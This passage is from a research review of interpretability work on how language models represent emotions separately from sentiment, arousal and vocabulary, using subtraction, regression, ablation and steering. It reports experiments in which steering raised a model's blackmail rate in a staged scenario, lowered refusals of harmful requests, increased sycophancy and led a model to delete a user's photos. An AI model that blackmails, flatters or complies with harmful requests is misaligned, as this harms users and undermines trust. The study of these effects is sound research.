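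Khan and colleagues' cleaned directions averaged 0.88 and 0.89 on Reddit comments, and Keeman's trained probes reached 0.93 to 0.99 on implicit scenarios. Both results are well above what valence alone could produce. However, the extra information might only be arousal, because eight emotions spaced evenly around a circle on valence and arousal axes could each reach an AUROC of 1.

### Comparing equally unpleasant emotions

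The most direct control is to compare emotions with about the same valence, which a sentiment direction can't separate. Bollepally and colleagues trained a separate probe for each pair of their ten emotions. The probe for "angry" and "lonely", which are both unpleasant, was 98.3 percent accurate. The probe for "furious" and "grateful" did no better, at 98.0 percent, so probes can separate emotions without a difference in valence. But a classifier based on word counts was 91.7 percent accurate on "angry" and "lonely", so vocabulary could explain most of that success. Both methods were less accurate on "devastated" and "sad", which are closer in meaning, at 75.5 percent for the probe and 66.7 percent for word counts.

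Even when two emotions have similar valence, the test material for them may not. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) describes a plan to compare images of fear with images of sadness to separate high arousal from negativity in a model that processes both images and text. But people rated the sad images as more negative than the fearful ones (−2.16 against −1.82) and slightly higher in arousal (3.75 against 3.41). A difference in responses to the two sets therefore couldn't show that the model responds to the higher arousal of fear, and might come from valence instead. To avoid this, researchers need ratings of the actual texts or images, not only of the emotion labels.

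Even a well-matched pair will differ in other ways. Fear and sadness usually differ in arousal. Fear and anger are closer in arousal but differ in dominance, the feeling of being in control. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) measured these qualities for 27 emotions in GloVe's static word vectors. It found that anger, annoyance and disgust still had more dominance than fear and nervousness after controlling for valence. A direction could therefore separate anger from fear through word associations with control, even if the model had not inferred what anyone feels.

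### Subtracting the sentiment component

Researchers can also remove sentiment from the emotion direction itself. If $v$ is the emotion direction and $s$ is a sentiment direction of length one, the corrected direction is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot s)\, s .$$

This is the same operation as neutral-component removal, but with a sentiment direction in place of the main axes of neutral text.

Suppose hidden states have only three numbers, which stand for valence, arousal and everything else. The sentiment direction is $s = (1, 0, 0)$, and the fear direction is $v = (-0.8, 0.6, 0)$, so the fear direction responds to unpleasant, intense text. The table gives the fear direction's scores on three texts.

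| Text | Hidden state | Raw fear score | Score after removing sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | (−2, 2, 0) | 2.8 | 2 |
| Bereavement | (−3, 0, 1) | 2.4 | 0 |
| Good news | (2, 1, 0) | −1.0 | 1 |

The raw direction barely distinguishes the threat from the bereavement. The bereavement scores 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 from valence alone, because it is very unpleasant even though it isn't frightening.

Since $v \cdot s = -0.8$, the subtraction gives $v' = (0, 0.6, 0)$, or (0, 1, 0) after rescaling to length one. The threat now scores 2 and the bereavement 0, so the direction separates fear from grief. But the good news scores 1, higher than the bereavement, because it is exciting. The corrected direction measures arousal, and someone who tested it only on threats and bereavements would probably mistake it for a direction specific to fear.

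Removing arousal as well would leave nothing, because this fear direction consists only of valence and arousal. Sun and colleagues describe emotion directions similarly, as combinations of valence and arousal. If a real fear direction still separated threats from other texts after researchers removed both, that would be evidence for something more specific.

The subtraction makes the emotion direction perpendicular to the sentiment direction, but the new scores can still correlate with sentiment if the texts' emotion and sentiment are correlated. If most of the bad news in a test set is alarming, a score that measures only arousal will still predict which texts are negative.

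### When the shared part belongs to the emotion

Subtracting the sentiment direction can remove too much. Fear is unpleasant, so a fear direction should arguably represent valence too. After the subtraction, it can at best represent what distinguishes fear from other equally unpleasant states.

Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, added an "angry" direction to the hidden states of Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. The resulting speech sounded more happy than angry, according to a separate emotion classifier. Moshi's directions for anger, happiness and surprise were very similar, so Kuli estimated the component that the emotion directions share and removed some or all of it. The table gives the classifier's average probabilities for speech produced with the "angry" direction.

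| Shared component removed | Angry | Happy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Half | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| All | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Removing half of the component shared by anger and happiness made the speech sound more angry than happy, but removing all of it almost eliminated the anger. The shared component can't be valence, since anger and happiness have opposite valence, but subtracting sentiment could similarly remove much of an emotion. Kuli rescaled each direction to the same length after the subtraction. When little of a direction remains, this also magnifies any errors in it.

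### Sentiment directions that already contain emotion

The result also depends on the texts that define sentiment. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes a valence direction built from passages about emotional states, including contentment and relief. In one passage, a doctor explains that the shadow on a scan is nothing to worry about. Relief is largely the end of fear, so subtracting this direction from a fear direction could remove some of the fear along with the sentiment. The valence axis that Radwan and colleagues extracted from nine emotional stories has the same problem.

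A small amount of emotion in the sentiment direction can make the correction fail. Suppose the negative texts used to estimate sentiment were slightly more intense than the positive ones, so the estimate is $s = (0.96, -0.28, 0)$ instead of (1, 0, 0). Its cosine similarity with the true valence axis is still 0.96. After subtraction and rescaling, the fear direction in the example becomes (0.28, 0.96, 0). The threat then scores 1.36, the bereavement −0.84 and the good news 1.52, so the fear direction responds more strongly to good news than to a threat.

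Reviews are probably a better source for a sentiment direction because they can be positive or negative without implying that anyone is afraid or grieving. Tigges and colleagues used the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", with adjectives such as "incredible" and "horrible". They extracted their sentiment direction from the hidden states at the adjective. The model processes text from left to right, so those hidden states can't contain information about a later verb such as "hated".

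A sentiment direction based on adjectives may mostly capture lexical sentiment. Subtracting it might leave behind the valence of a situation described in neutral words, such as six withdrawals from a college fund. The choice of layer and token also matters, so the sentiment direction should come from the same layer and tokens as the emotion direction. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) found that information about sentiment was most concentrated in the middle layers of Llama models, and that the last token was not always the best place to read it.

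Subtracting a single direction is also unlikely to remove all the sentiment. When Radwan and colleagues deleted their valence axis from the hidden states of Qwen3 4B and retrained a sentiment classifier, its AUROC on film reviews fell only from 0.909 to 0.907. The hidden states evidently carry the same information along other directions, and an emotion direction may overlap with those too. One check is to score positive and negative reviews on the corrected emotion direction, since the subtraction was incomplete if the scores still separate them.

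### Adding a sentiment score to a regression

A regression can test whether an emotion score predicts the emotion of a text better than sentiment does by itself. To predict whether a text implies fear, for example, researchers could fit

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1\,(h \cdot v) + b_2\,(h \cdot s),$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of fear and $h$ is the hidden state. If the test texts are all unpleasant and $b_1$ is clearly positive, the fear direction contributes something that the sentiment score doesn't.

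Regression is closely related to subtraction. In the example with three texts, adding 0.8 times the sentiment score to the raw fear score gives corrected scores, before rescaling, of 1.2 for the threat, 0 for the bereavement and 0.6 for the good news. Subtraction takes the weight of 0.8 from the angle between the two directions, whereas regression uses the weight that best predicts the labels. Regression can therefore account for correlations between sentiment and arousal in the texts. However, if the fear and sentiment scores are almost the same, you can't tell from a small sample which of them predicts the labels.

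Controlling for sentiment with a poor score makes the emotion direction look more specific than it is. VADER's scores often have the wrong sign for the emotion in Keeman's *AIPsy-Affect* scenarios, so entering them in the regression would leave most of the valence uncontrolled, and its effect could be mistaken for an effect of the emotion score. Human ratings of how pleasant each situation is would be a better control.

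Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, used a regression of this kind to study jealousy in eight models. They extracted a direction for jealousy and one for each of two causes: another person's superior performance, and how much the activity matters to the person who was outdone. They also extracted one for an irrelevant detail, whether the event happened on a Tuesday or a Thursday. They used subtraction to make the cause and weekday directions perpendicular to one another, then predicted the jealousy score from the scores on these three directions.

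The test texts describe situations without explicit emotional cues. In one, a player who has dreamed of becoming the ace pitcher stays on the bench while a teammate gets the position. In the middle and later layers, both causes predicted the jealousy score, while the weekday had almost no effect.

This is a good design to adapt, but it doesn't control for sentiment. Losing a cherished position to a teammate is also the most unpleasant of the situations, so a general negativity direction might produce similar results. The weekday doesn't rule this out, because it shouldn't affect negativity either. It would be more useful to add a sentiment score and situations in which the player loses just as much but nobody else benefits, for example because the team folds.

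### Removing directions from the hidden states

Ablation tests whether a model's output depends on a direction or group of directions. Researchers remove the part of the hidden states that lies along those directions while the model runs and measure how much performance drops. Because any damage might lower performance, they compare the drop with the drop from removing random directions.

Radwan found that removing a valence axis lowered accuracy on film reviews by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points in three models. Removing a random direction of the same length lowered it by less than 1 point on average. Matching the lengths doesn't make the comparison fair, because hidden states may vary much more along the valence axis than along a random direction, so removing the axis may change them far more. Part of the difference in accuracy could be due to the size of the change.

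Khan and colleagues measured this difference for their eight emotion directions, which span a seven-dimensional subspace because the eight vectors add up to zero. In the smaller of their two models, removing this subspace changed the hidden states by 4.7 percent, measured by squared length, whereas removing a random seven-dimensional subspace changed them by 0.8 percent. In the larger model, the figures were 8.1 and 0.35 percent, a ratio of about 23.

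To make the comparison fair, they removed only a fraction $\beta$ of the emotion component:

$$h' = h - \beta\, Q Q^{\top} h .$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the emotion subspace. For each text, they chose $\beta$ so that the change was as large as the one caused by removing a random subspace. The squared size of the change grows with $\beta^2$, so the averages above imply that they removed only about 41 percent of the emotion component in the smaller model and 21 percent in the larger one. The test is conservative because most of the component is still available to the model.

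A drop in performance also doesn't show that the removed subspace holds all the relevant information. Xing and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by six emotion directions from the hidden states of a model recognising emotions in images. Accuracy fell more than when they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, but the model could still recognise some of the emotions.

### Emotion and sentiment in two Qwen models

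Khan and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of emotion directions with a sentiment direction, using the instruct versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. For each model, they computed two sentiment directions, one from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset and one from tweets in TweetEval, by subtracting the mean hidden state of negative texts from that of positive texts.

They first asked how much of each sentiment direction $d$ lies in the emotion subspace:

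$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\lVert Q Q^{\top} d \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2}.$$

They also averaged the four pleasant emotion directions, subtracted the average of the four unpleasant ones, and compared the resulting valence direction with the sentiment direction. The table gives the results before and after removing the neutral component.

| Model and texts | Coverage before | Coverage after | Cosine before | Cosine after |
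|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, film reviews | 50% | 50% | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| 3B, film reviews | 41% | 41% | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 0.5B, tweets | 59% | 67% | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 3B, tweets | 57% | 63% | 0.17 | 0.66 |

The emotion subspace covered 67 percent of the sentiment direction, while random subspaces of the same dimension covered about 1 percent or less, so the overlap between emotion and sentiment is large. But the covered part of the sentiment direction is a single line in the subspace, and the other six dimensions may carry arousal, distinctions between emotions, vocabulary or noise. The 67 percent therefore doesn't measure how much of each emotion direction is sentiment.

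Before neutral-component removal, the cosines were so low that emotion and sentiment seemed almost unrelated. The raw valence direction probably had a large component along the single axis that holds more than 99 percent of the variance on neutral text, which hid its similarity to sentiment. A low cosine between a raw emotion direction and a sentiment direction is therefore weak evidence that the emotion direction is specific.

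Classifiers given only the eight emotion scores labelled 89 to 91 percent of tweets correctly. Classifiers given the whole hidden state did only slightly better, with 91.7 percent in the smaller model and 93.5 percent in the larger one. On film reviews, accuracy was 81.9 and 79.1 percent with the emotion scores, compared with 89.1 and 91.3 percent with the whole hidden state. Classifiers given scores on random directions reached 53 to 63 percent. The emotion scores thus contain most of the sentiment information in tweets and somewhat less in film reviews.

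The ablation results were much weaker. Removing the full emotion subspace reduced accuracy on 600 tweets by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger one. When the researchers matched the size of the change, removing the emotion subspace reduced accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 points more than removing random subspaces. With cleaned directions, the extra losses were 2.23 and 1.19 points.

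All four effects remained significant after a Holm correction, which adjusts for the number of tests, but the larger model's results only just passed, with adjusted p-values of 0.042 and 0.048. Stricter confidence intervals for that model included zero. On film reviews, the extra losses were between 0.15 and 0.66 points, and none was significant after the correction. Khan and colleagues call both analyses exploratory, partly because they had already inspected the tweets.

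They also ran a regression that predicted a text's true sentiment from its emotion scores and a sentiment score, which measured how strongly the model favored answering "positive" over "negative". Adding the emotion scores to the sentiment score raised accuracy on tweets by 6.3 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger one. On 20,000 Amazon reviews, which were not used in training, the change ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 1.6.

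All of these tests measure either what information emotion directions carry about sentiment or how they affect it. Khan and colleagues didn't remove the sentiment direction and test whether the remainder could still distinguish anger from fear. They could do so with the directions and labelled comments they already have, although emotion words in the comments would make the result harder to interpret.

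### How *The Pain Axis* separates pain from its neighbours

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, tried harder than most to separate pain from other unpleasant states. They wrote 100 sentences about five kinds of pain and 100 control sentences, also of five kinds. Three kinds of control are also unpleasant: fear without harm, negative emotion (mainly anger and disgust), and bad events in the world. The other two are bodily sensations that don't hurt and neutral statements. The pain direction is the mean hidden state for the pain sentences minus the mean for all the controls.

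They wrote further sets that they didn't use for the extraction. One describes intense positive experiences, which tests for arousal. Another describes injuries but states that the person feels no pain, which keeps much of the injury vocabulary. On the direction they mainly used, these painless injuries scored below pain in all 25 models but above the other controls, so the direction responds partly to injury itself. (Averaged static word vectors also separate pain from the core controls, so that result doesn't rule out word associations.)

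When the researchers subtracted only neutral sentences from each category, the pain direction had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with a fear direction and 0.77 with a negative-emotion direction. When they subtracted pooled controls instead, the similarities fell to 0.12 and 0.21. They explain that the pooled controls include fear and negative emotion, so subtracting them pushes the pain direction away from both. The low similarities are therefore not strong evidence that pain is distinct from general negativity.

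A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that each unpleasant category consists of one unit of general negativity and one unit of something specific to it, that bodily sensations have only a specific unit, and that neutral sentences have neither. Three of the five controls are negative, so the subtraction leaves the pain direction with 0.4 units of negativity and −0.2 units of whatever is specific to fear. Its cosine with the fear direction is then 0.12, compared with 0.50 for the same texts if only neutral sentences are subtracted.

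The largest remaining overlap was with sadness, at 0.38. Tagliabue and colleagues point out that sadness is the control closest in content to psychological suffering. But the sadness sentences weren't among the controls they subtracted, and that omission alone would raise the cosine in the calculation from 0.12 to 0.25. To compare the overlaps with fear and sadness fairly, researchers should treat both the same way during extraction.

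In a follow-up on Llama 3.1 8B, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that the pain direction had a cosine similarity of 0.24 with joy, 0.16 with anger and 0.00 with calm. A direction for general negativity shouldn't be closer to joy than to anger. The difference between joy and calm suggests that arousal may contribute, but cosines from one model aren't enough to establish this.

### Directions that rank texts in opposite orders

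Tagliabue and colleagues' better evidence comes from 420 short conversations. The user insults, threatens or dismisses the model in some, and describes their own suffering in others. The table gives average scores, in standard deviations from each model's mean across all conversations.

| Direction | Harm aimed at the model | Suffering user |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 |
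| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 |

In all 25 models, the pain direction ranks the two kinds of conversation in the opposite order from the harm and suffering directions. If all three mainly measured sentiment, they should rank them in the same order. This reversal is much harder to explain by general negativity than a low cosine is, because it doesn't depend on the baseline used to judge whether two directions are similar.

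It is less clear that the direction represents pain. Users' descriptions of a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone had the lowest average score of all 21 categories, below casual chat. Tagliabue and colleagues argue that the direction represents one's own pain, not someone else's. But they acknowledge that they measured it just before the model's reply, so it might represent the pain of whoever speaks next.

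The direction may also respond to the model being addressed. Neutral conversations averaged −0.35, while messages that praised or comforted the model averaged −0.03. This increase is about 41 percent as large as the increase from neutral conversations to harmful ones.

To control for wording, the researchers rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves, such as changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The pain score's rise above neutral conversations shrank by about half, while the fear and negative-emotion scores fell much less. Since most of the words stayed the same, this is good evidence that the pain direction responds to more than vocabulary and general sentiment. Either of those could still explain the half of the rise that remained.

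A steering experiment on a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model shows why one comparison between similar states isn't enough. The model had to choose between a button that deleted the user's photos and another button. When the other button did nothing, the model chose deletion 75 percent of the time with the pain direction, 59 percent with a sadness direction and 3 percent with a fear direction. When the other button turned on a lamp, the rates were 83 percent for pain, 10 percent for sadness and 7 percent for fear. The first comparison alone would have suggested that pain and sadness have nearly the same effect.

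The conversation design would also work for emotion directions. Researchers could test fear and grief directions on implicit scenarios about threats and losses, matched for average valence. The fear direction should score higher on the threats and the grief direction on the losses. Arousal could produce the same pattern, since threats are usually more intense, so some scenarios would need to describe quiet dread or violent grief.

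### The missing test on implicit scenarios

No published study appears to have removed a general sentiment direction from emotion directions and then compared emotions of equal valence on scenarios that only imply them. *AIPsy-Affect* already provides scenarios for this test, covering rage, terror, grief and loathing in the same kinds of situation. Researchers could take emotion directions from other texts, subtract a sentiment direction estimated from reviews, and compute the AUROC for distinguishing each pair of these four emotions.

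If subtracting the sentiment component lowered the AUROCs to about 0.5, while subtracting random components of the same size had little effect, the original directions would have relied mostly on sentiment to separate the scenarios. If the AUROCs stayed high and the corrected directions no longer separated positive reviews from negative ones, sentiment could not be the main explanation. Arousal, dominance or situational vocabulary could still be responsible. Applying the same subtraction to averaged static word vectors would show how much of the remaining separation the words alone can produce.

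## Does steering show that a direction carries an emotion rather than its vocabulary?

Steering experiments show that some directions change a model's choices even when the text contains no additional emotional words. But most of this evidence concerns valence, and few experiments test whether directions for equally unpleasant emotions, such as anger and fear, affect behaviour differently.

The argument for steering is that it can show more than a high projection score can, because a detector for the word "desperate" could also produce a high score. If adding the direction makes the model behave as a desperate person would, the direction must also have some connection to that behaviour. In one staged scenario, Sofroniew and colleagues raised the model's blackmail rate from 22 to 72 percent by steering towards "desperate" with a vector only 5 percent as long as a typical hidden state.

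Steering also changes which words the model writes, and those words influence what it writes next. A model that has just written that it has only minutes left may continue with a threat because threats often follow such sentences in stories. Steering may also do no more than make the tone more negative. To show that a direction carries more than vocabulary, an experiment therefore has to find an effect that doesn't depend on emotional wording. To show that the direction carries a particular emotion, it also has to find an effect that a change in valence alone can't produce.

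### The words that a direction promotes

To choose its next token, a model gives each token $t$ a score, which is the dot product of the final hidden state $h$ with a fixed output vector $u_t$. If we add a direction $v$ at strength $\alpha$, the score becomes

$$(h + \alpha v)\cdot u_t = h \cdot u_t + \alpha\,(v \cdot u_t).$$

If we ignore a rescaling step just before the scores are computed, adding the direction raises the score of any token whose output vector points in a similar direction. Each extra unit of score multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7 relative to a token whose score stays the same.

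Sofroniew and colleagues used this calculation to find the tokens that 12 of their directions promote or suppress most. The table gives examples for four of them. Some tokens are pieces of words.

| Direction | Tokens it promotes | Tokens it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | "desperate", "urgent", "bankrupt" | "pleased", "amusing", "enjoying" |
| Sad | "grief", "tears", "lonely", "crying" | "excited", "excitement" |
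| Afraid | "panic", "trem", "terror" | "enthusiasm", "enjoyed" |
| Calm | "relax", "enjoyed", "amusing" | "desperate", "desper" |

The promoted tokens include both emotion words and situational vocabulary, and the suppressed ones mostly have the opposite valence. The stories used to build the "desperate" direction don't contain that word, so the direction can't promote it simply because it appeared in them. But associations between "desperate" and the words in the stories could produce the same list.

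The calculation covers only the direct effect on the output, and later layers can also use the added activity in other ways. The list therefore shows that the direction can act through vocabulary, but not that this is the only way it acts.

Steering might also bring in content from the original stories. When asked "What just happened?", the steered model usually replied that it had no context rather than inventing an event. This suggests that steering doesn't bring in story content, but the question leaves little room for a story. When the model had to complete "He feels", steering did add situations. The "desperate" direction produced a man who had called 58 times, and the "nervous" direction produced one waiting for a doctor to speak.

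Strong steering can also leave a text with little besides a changed tone. When Choi and Weber steered a model towards joy or anger, three raters clearly distinguished the two sets of texts by valence. But the anger texts contained a lot of profanity and averaged only 2.43 for coherence, near the bottom of the scale, compared with 8.45 for the joy texts. Such texts show that the direction promotes angry language, but they provide little evidence about whether it does anything else.

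### A lexical explanation for refusals

Sun and colleagues propose that emotion-related steering changes behaviour through the words that make up that behaviour, a mechanism they call lexical mediation. They steered Llama 3.1 8B along their valence and arousal axes while it responded to harmful requests. Steering toward higher arousal made refusals less common, while steering along random directions had little effect.

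Their explanation is that typical refusal and compliance words have different positions on the two axes. "I can't" appears in 77 percent of the model's refusals and none of its other replies, while "Here" appears in 19 percent of helpful replies. Without steering, refusal tokens had 89.6 percent of the probability at the start of a reply, and the model refused 86.5 percent of requests. Steering towards higher arousal at a strength of 0.30 lowered these figures to 65.4 and 59.5 percent.

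These changes don't show that the words cause the refusals, because a model that was going to refuse for another reason would also be more likely to begin with "I can't". Sun and colleagues therefore recorded the scores of 21 tokens typical of refusal or compliance at the first position of the reply and kept them fixed at every later position. The table gives the refusal rates.

| Steering | No tokens frozen | 21 typical tokens frozen | 21 random tokens frozen |
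|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 26.0% | 86.5% |
| Strength −0.10 | 90.0% | 44.0% | 90.0% |

Freezing these tokens sharply lowers the refusal rate but makes the steering effect larger, although Sun and colleagues conclude that both collapse. Steering raises the refusal rate by 3.5 percentage points without freezing and by 18 points with it. The rate without freezing is near 90 percent and has little room to rise, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, since steering multiplies the odds of refusal by 1.4 without freezing and by 2.2 with it.

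This doesn't refute lexical mediation either, because the frozen scores may already include the effect of steering on the first token. Freezing them at their values from a run without steering would be more informative. The random tokens are also a poor control, because most of them start with scores too low to matter. Refusal tokens start with high scores, and keeping those scores high throughout the reply could disrupt its wording.

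Even if steering changes refusals entirely by making certain words more or less likely, those words are "can't" and "Here" rather than emotion words like "angry" or "calm". An experiment that excludes emotion words from the output can therefore still have a lexical explanation. Measuring answers with no positive or negative charge, such as single letters, is safer.

Sun and colleagues' results for sycophancy come closer to this. On multiple-choice political questions, the model agreed with the user's stated opinion 78 percent of the time without steering. Steering arousal by −0.30 lowered this to 61 percent, and steering it by +0.30 raised it to 84 percent. The frozen-token test covers only refusals, so it doesn't explain this effect, and Sun and colleagues don't claim that lexical mediation is the only mechanism.

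### Replies that sound angry

Wang and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 3B without an emotional instruction by adding each emotion direction to the hidden state of the last input token in layers 11 to 20. Overall, steering succeeded in 91.22 percent of replies to new descriptions of events. The success rate was between 93 and 100 percent for five emotions, but only 68 percent for surprise.

GPT-4o-mini judged whether the style of each reply matched a named target emotion, with a focus on tone and attitude. Its prompt didn't include an instruction to ignore emotion words, so a reply such as "I'm furious about this" could count as a success. The result shows that the directions reliably change how the model writes, including in response to events not used to extract them, but they may only be promoting suitable vocabulary. Activation patching between explicit and implicit texts has a similar weakness,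 because it may transfer only the answer word.

The researchers also intervened on the neurons and attention heads that contribute most to each direction, which raised the success rate to 99.65 percent. They cite spontaneous expressions such as "Whoa?!" as a sign that the model generates emotion internally and isn't just following an instruction. But a direction that only promoted emotional vocabulary would also make "Whoa" more likely. To rule this out, they could prevent the model from writing emotion words and exclamations, then ask people whether the text still conveys the emotion.

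### Choosing between activities

The preference experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues avoids this problem because the model answers only with a letter. They wrote a list of 64 activities, from explaining science to helping someone commit fraud, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which of two it would prefer. They used all 4,032 ordered pairs, so each activity appeared equally often as option A and option B. They then used the answers to calculate an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess, for each activity.

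They then divided the activities into two groups and steered on the tokens that described the activities in one group. Steering with the "blissful" direction raised the Elo scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and steering with the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons would win 77 percent of them after a gain of 212 points and 15 percent after a loss of 303.

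The researchers repeated this with 35 directions. Before steering, they had measured how strongly activity along each direction correlated with the model's preferences. These correlations predicted how much steering changed the preferences ($r = 0.85$).

This is good evidence that steering does more than change the emotional wording of the output. The model writes no emotional text before it answers, and the letters A and B are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The steering also acts on the description of the activity rather than where the model answers, so it can't directly make either letter more likely.

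Steering may still have much the same effect as adding an emotion word to the text. If the "blissful" direction makes the model process "format data into tables" as though it read "blissfully format data into tables", the model could choose that option because of the word's associations. Adding the word to the text without steering would show how large such an effect can be.

Some of the 212 points may also come from steering so strongly that the model lost track of what the activity was. When the researchers asked the model to describe the activities, steering with "blissful" at a strength of 0.3 made it describe fraud against elderly people as "delightful and heartwarming". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, the description no longer mentioned fraud. Shifts at lower strengths, where the descriptions remain accurate, would be better evidence of a changed preference.

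### When the visible text stays the same

The best evidence that steering affects more than visible wording comes from *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. The researchers told a model that it was in one of two zones with meaningless names, such as K7 and M2, and asked it to describe its experience there, six times for each zone. They steered the model along a valence direction during the descriptions of one zone, then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

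Positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, but it also made the descriptions of that zone more pleasant. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran the finished transcript through the model again without steering. This kept the text the same but changed the key–value cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens for use in processing later ones. The text alone still influenced the choice, but the original cache had an additional effect.

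In a second version, the model wrote all the descriptions without steering. The researchers then steered the model only while it reprocessed one zone's text to build the cache. The words were therefore identical in every condition, and steering was off when the model chose.

They measured the preference for the steered zone $S$ over the other zone $U$ as

$$m = \log p_S - \log p_U,$$

where $p_S$ and $p_U$ are the probabilities of the two names. In one example, steering raised $m$ from 1.78 to 3.53. This increased the odds of choosing the steered zone from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1, although it was already the more likely choice.

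Several controls make a general disruption of the model an unlikely explanation:

- Steering along 24 random directions of the same length had much smaller effects in the main model, OLMo 2 32B.
- Directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow also had smaller effects than valence in the five models that showed a clear valence effect.
- Reversing the valence direction generally reversed the effect, as did asking which zone to avoid.
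- In most models, steering hardly changed how accurately the model could repeat the descriptions, so it didn't simply erase their content.

The effect was clear in five of the seven models, all except Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. When the researchers combined the questions about continuing and avoiding, the valence direction had a larger effect than any random direction in all seven models. But in Qwen3 32B this effect came entirely from the question about avoiding, and in Gemma it shrank at the highest steering strengths.

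These results rule out changes in the visible text as the full explanation, but word associations inside the model could still explain the effect. A steered hidden state might resemble one that the word "serene" would produce, even though "serene" doesn't appear in the text. Steering with a direction extracted from isolated positive and negative words would show whether lexical sentiment is enough to produce the effect.

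The researchers also gave OLMo a tool for removing the steering. The model used it on about 35 percent of turns under strong negative steering and 21 percent under weaker negative steering, compared with 4 to 5 percent under positive steering and 7 percent with random directions. This experiment didn't hold the text fixed, so the model may have been responding to its own steered replies.

A lack of behavioural effects can be hard to interpret, because a direction can carry information that the model has not yet learned to use for a particular choice. In OLMo, the valence direction in the base model was almost identical to the one in the final model (cosine similarity above 0.99), but steering along it had little effect on the base model's choices. The effect appeared mainly during preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

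### Are the effects specific to one emotion?

Neither experiment on choices provides much evidence that a direction carries a specific emotion. The zone experiment, by design, combines distress, frustration, weariness and dread into a single negative average. In the experiment on activities, emotions that a language model rated as more pleasant tended to have directions whose activity correlated more positively with the model's preferences (a correlation of 0.76). Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that valence largely explains the link between emotion directions and preferences.

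Wang and colleagues' results for Llama look more specific, because steering produced the intended style for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. But the judge only had to decide whether a reply matched the emotion named in its prompt, so it might have accepted the same angry reply for both anger and disgust. Asking it to choose one of the six emotions without being told the target would show how often the directions produce the right emotion rather than a related one.

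The success of steering can depend heavily on valence. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5 7B, the same kind of steering produced the intended emotion in more than 92 percent of replies for happiness and surprise, but in less than 5 percent for each of the four negative emotions. They suggest that safety training makes the model resist expressing negative emotions. That can't be the whole explanation, because a stronger intervention on selected neurons and attention heads produced disgust in every reply but anger in only 18 percent.

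The effects on blackmail are better evidence against a pure valence account. Steering with "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail despite their opposite valence, whereas "desperate" increased it. Directions that only changed valence should not produce this pattern. But strong steering can also interfere with planning. At high strength, the "angry" direction reduced blackmail because the model revealed the secret to the whole company and lost its leverage. Steering with random directions of the same length would show how much of the reduction from "happy" and "sad" is due to disruption.

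Sun and colleagues found that arousal controlled refusals more consistently than valence did, which shows that arousal has effects separate from those of positive or negative sentiment. But arousal alone doesn't distinguish anger, fear and excitement, which are all high-arousal emotions. The closest existing comparison of unpleasant states is Tagliabue and colleagues' button experiment with pain, sadness and fear directions, but those directions may have differed in how negative they were.

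### A test with anger and fear

A stronger test would use two emotions that are equally unpleasant but should lead to opposite choices. Suppose a neighbour has parked across a character's driveway. An angry character might knock on the neighbour's door, while a frightened one would be more likely to stay inside. The researchers would use the same neutral description of the situation in every condition.

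Researchers would extract anger and fear directions from scenarios that imply each emotion without naming it and that people had rated as equally unpleasant. They would then check that both directions had the same component along an independent sentiment direction. They would scale the two directions to equal length and steer only while the model processed the description. They would then turn steering off and have the model choose A or B, swapping the letters in half of the trials. If the model had to explain its reasoning first, they would set the probability of emotion words and their close synonyms to zero.

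The test would also need a direction for the word "furious", taken from text that doesn't describe an angry situation. Researchers could extract it by comparing spelling questions and dictionary entries that contain the word with the same sentences containing neutral words instead. The table gives the simplest predictions.

| What steering changes | Anger direction | Fear direction | "Furious" as a word |
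|---|---|---|---|
| Only valence | Same change as fear | Same change as anger | Change in the same direction |
| Word associations | More knocking | Less knocking | More knocking |
| The implied emotion | More knocking | Less knocking | Little or no change |

If steering with the anger and fear directions had opposite effects, that would be strong evidence against the valence account. Arousal wouldn't explain the difference either, because both emotions are intense. If the "furious" direction had little effect at the same strength, associations with the emotion word would also be an unlikely explanation. If it had the same effect as the anger direction, the result would be ambiguous, because even a spelling question about "furious" may activate the model's concept of anger.

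Testing for the effect of situational vocabulary would require a separate control, such as a direction built from shuffled versions of the anger scenarios. Because anger and fear also differ in dominance, a direction for dominance could produce the same opposite choices. Adding disgust and grief, each with its own expected choice, would make the dominance explanation easier to test.
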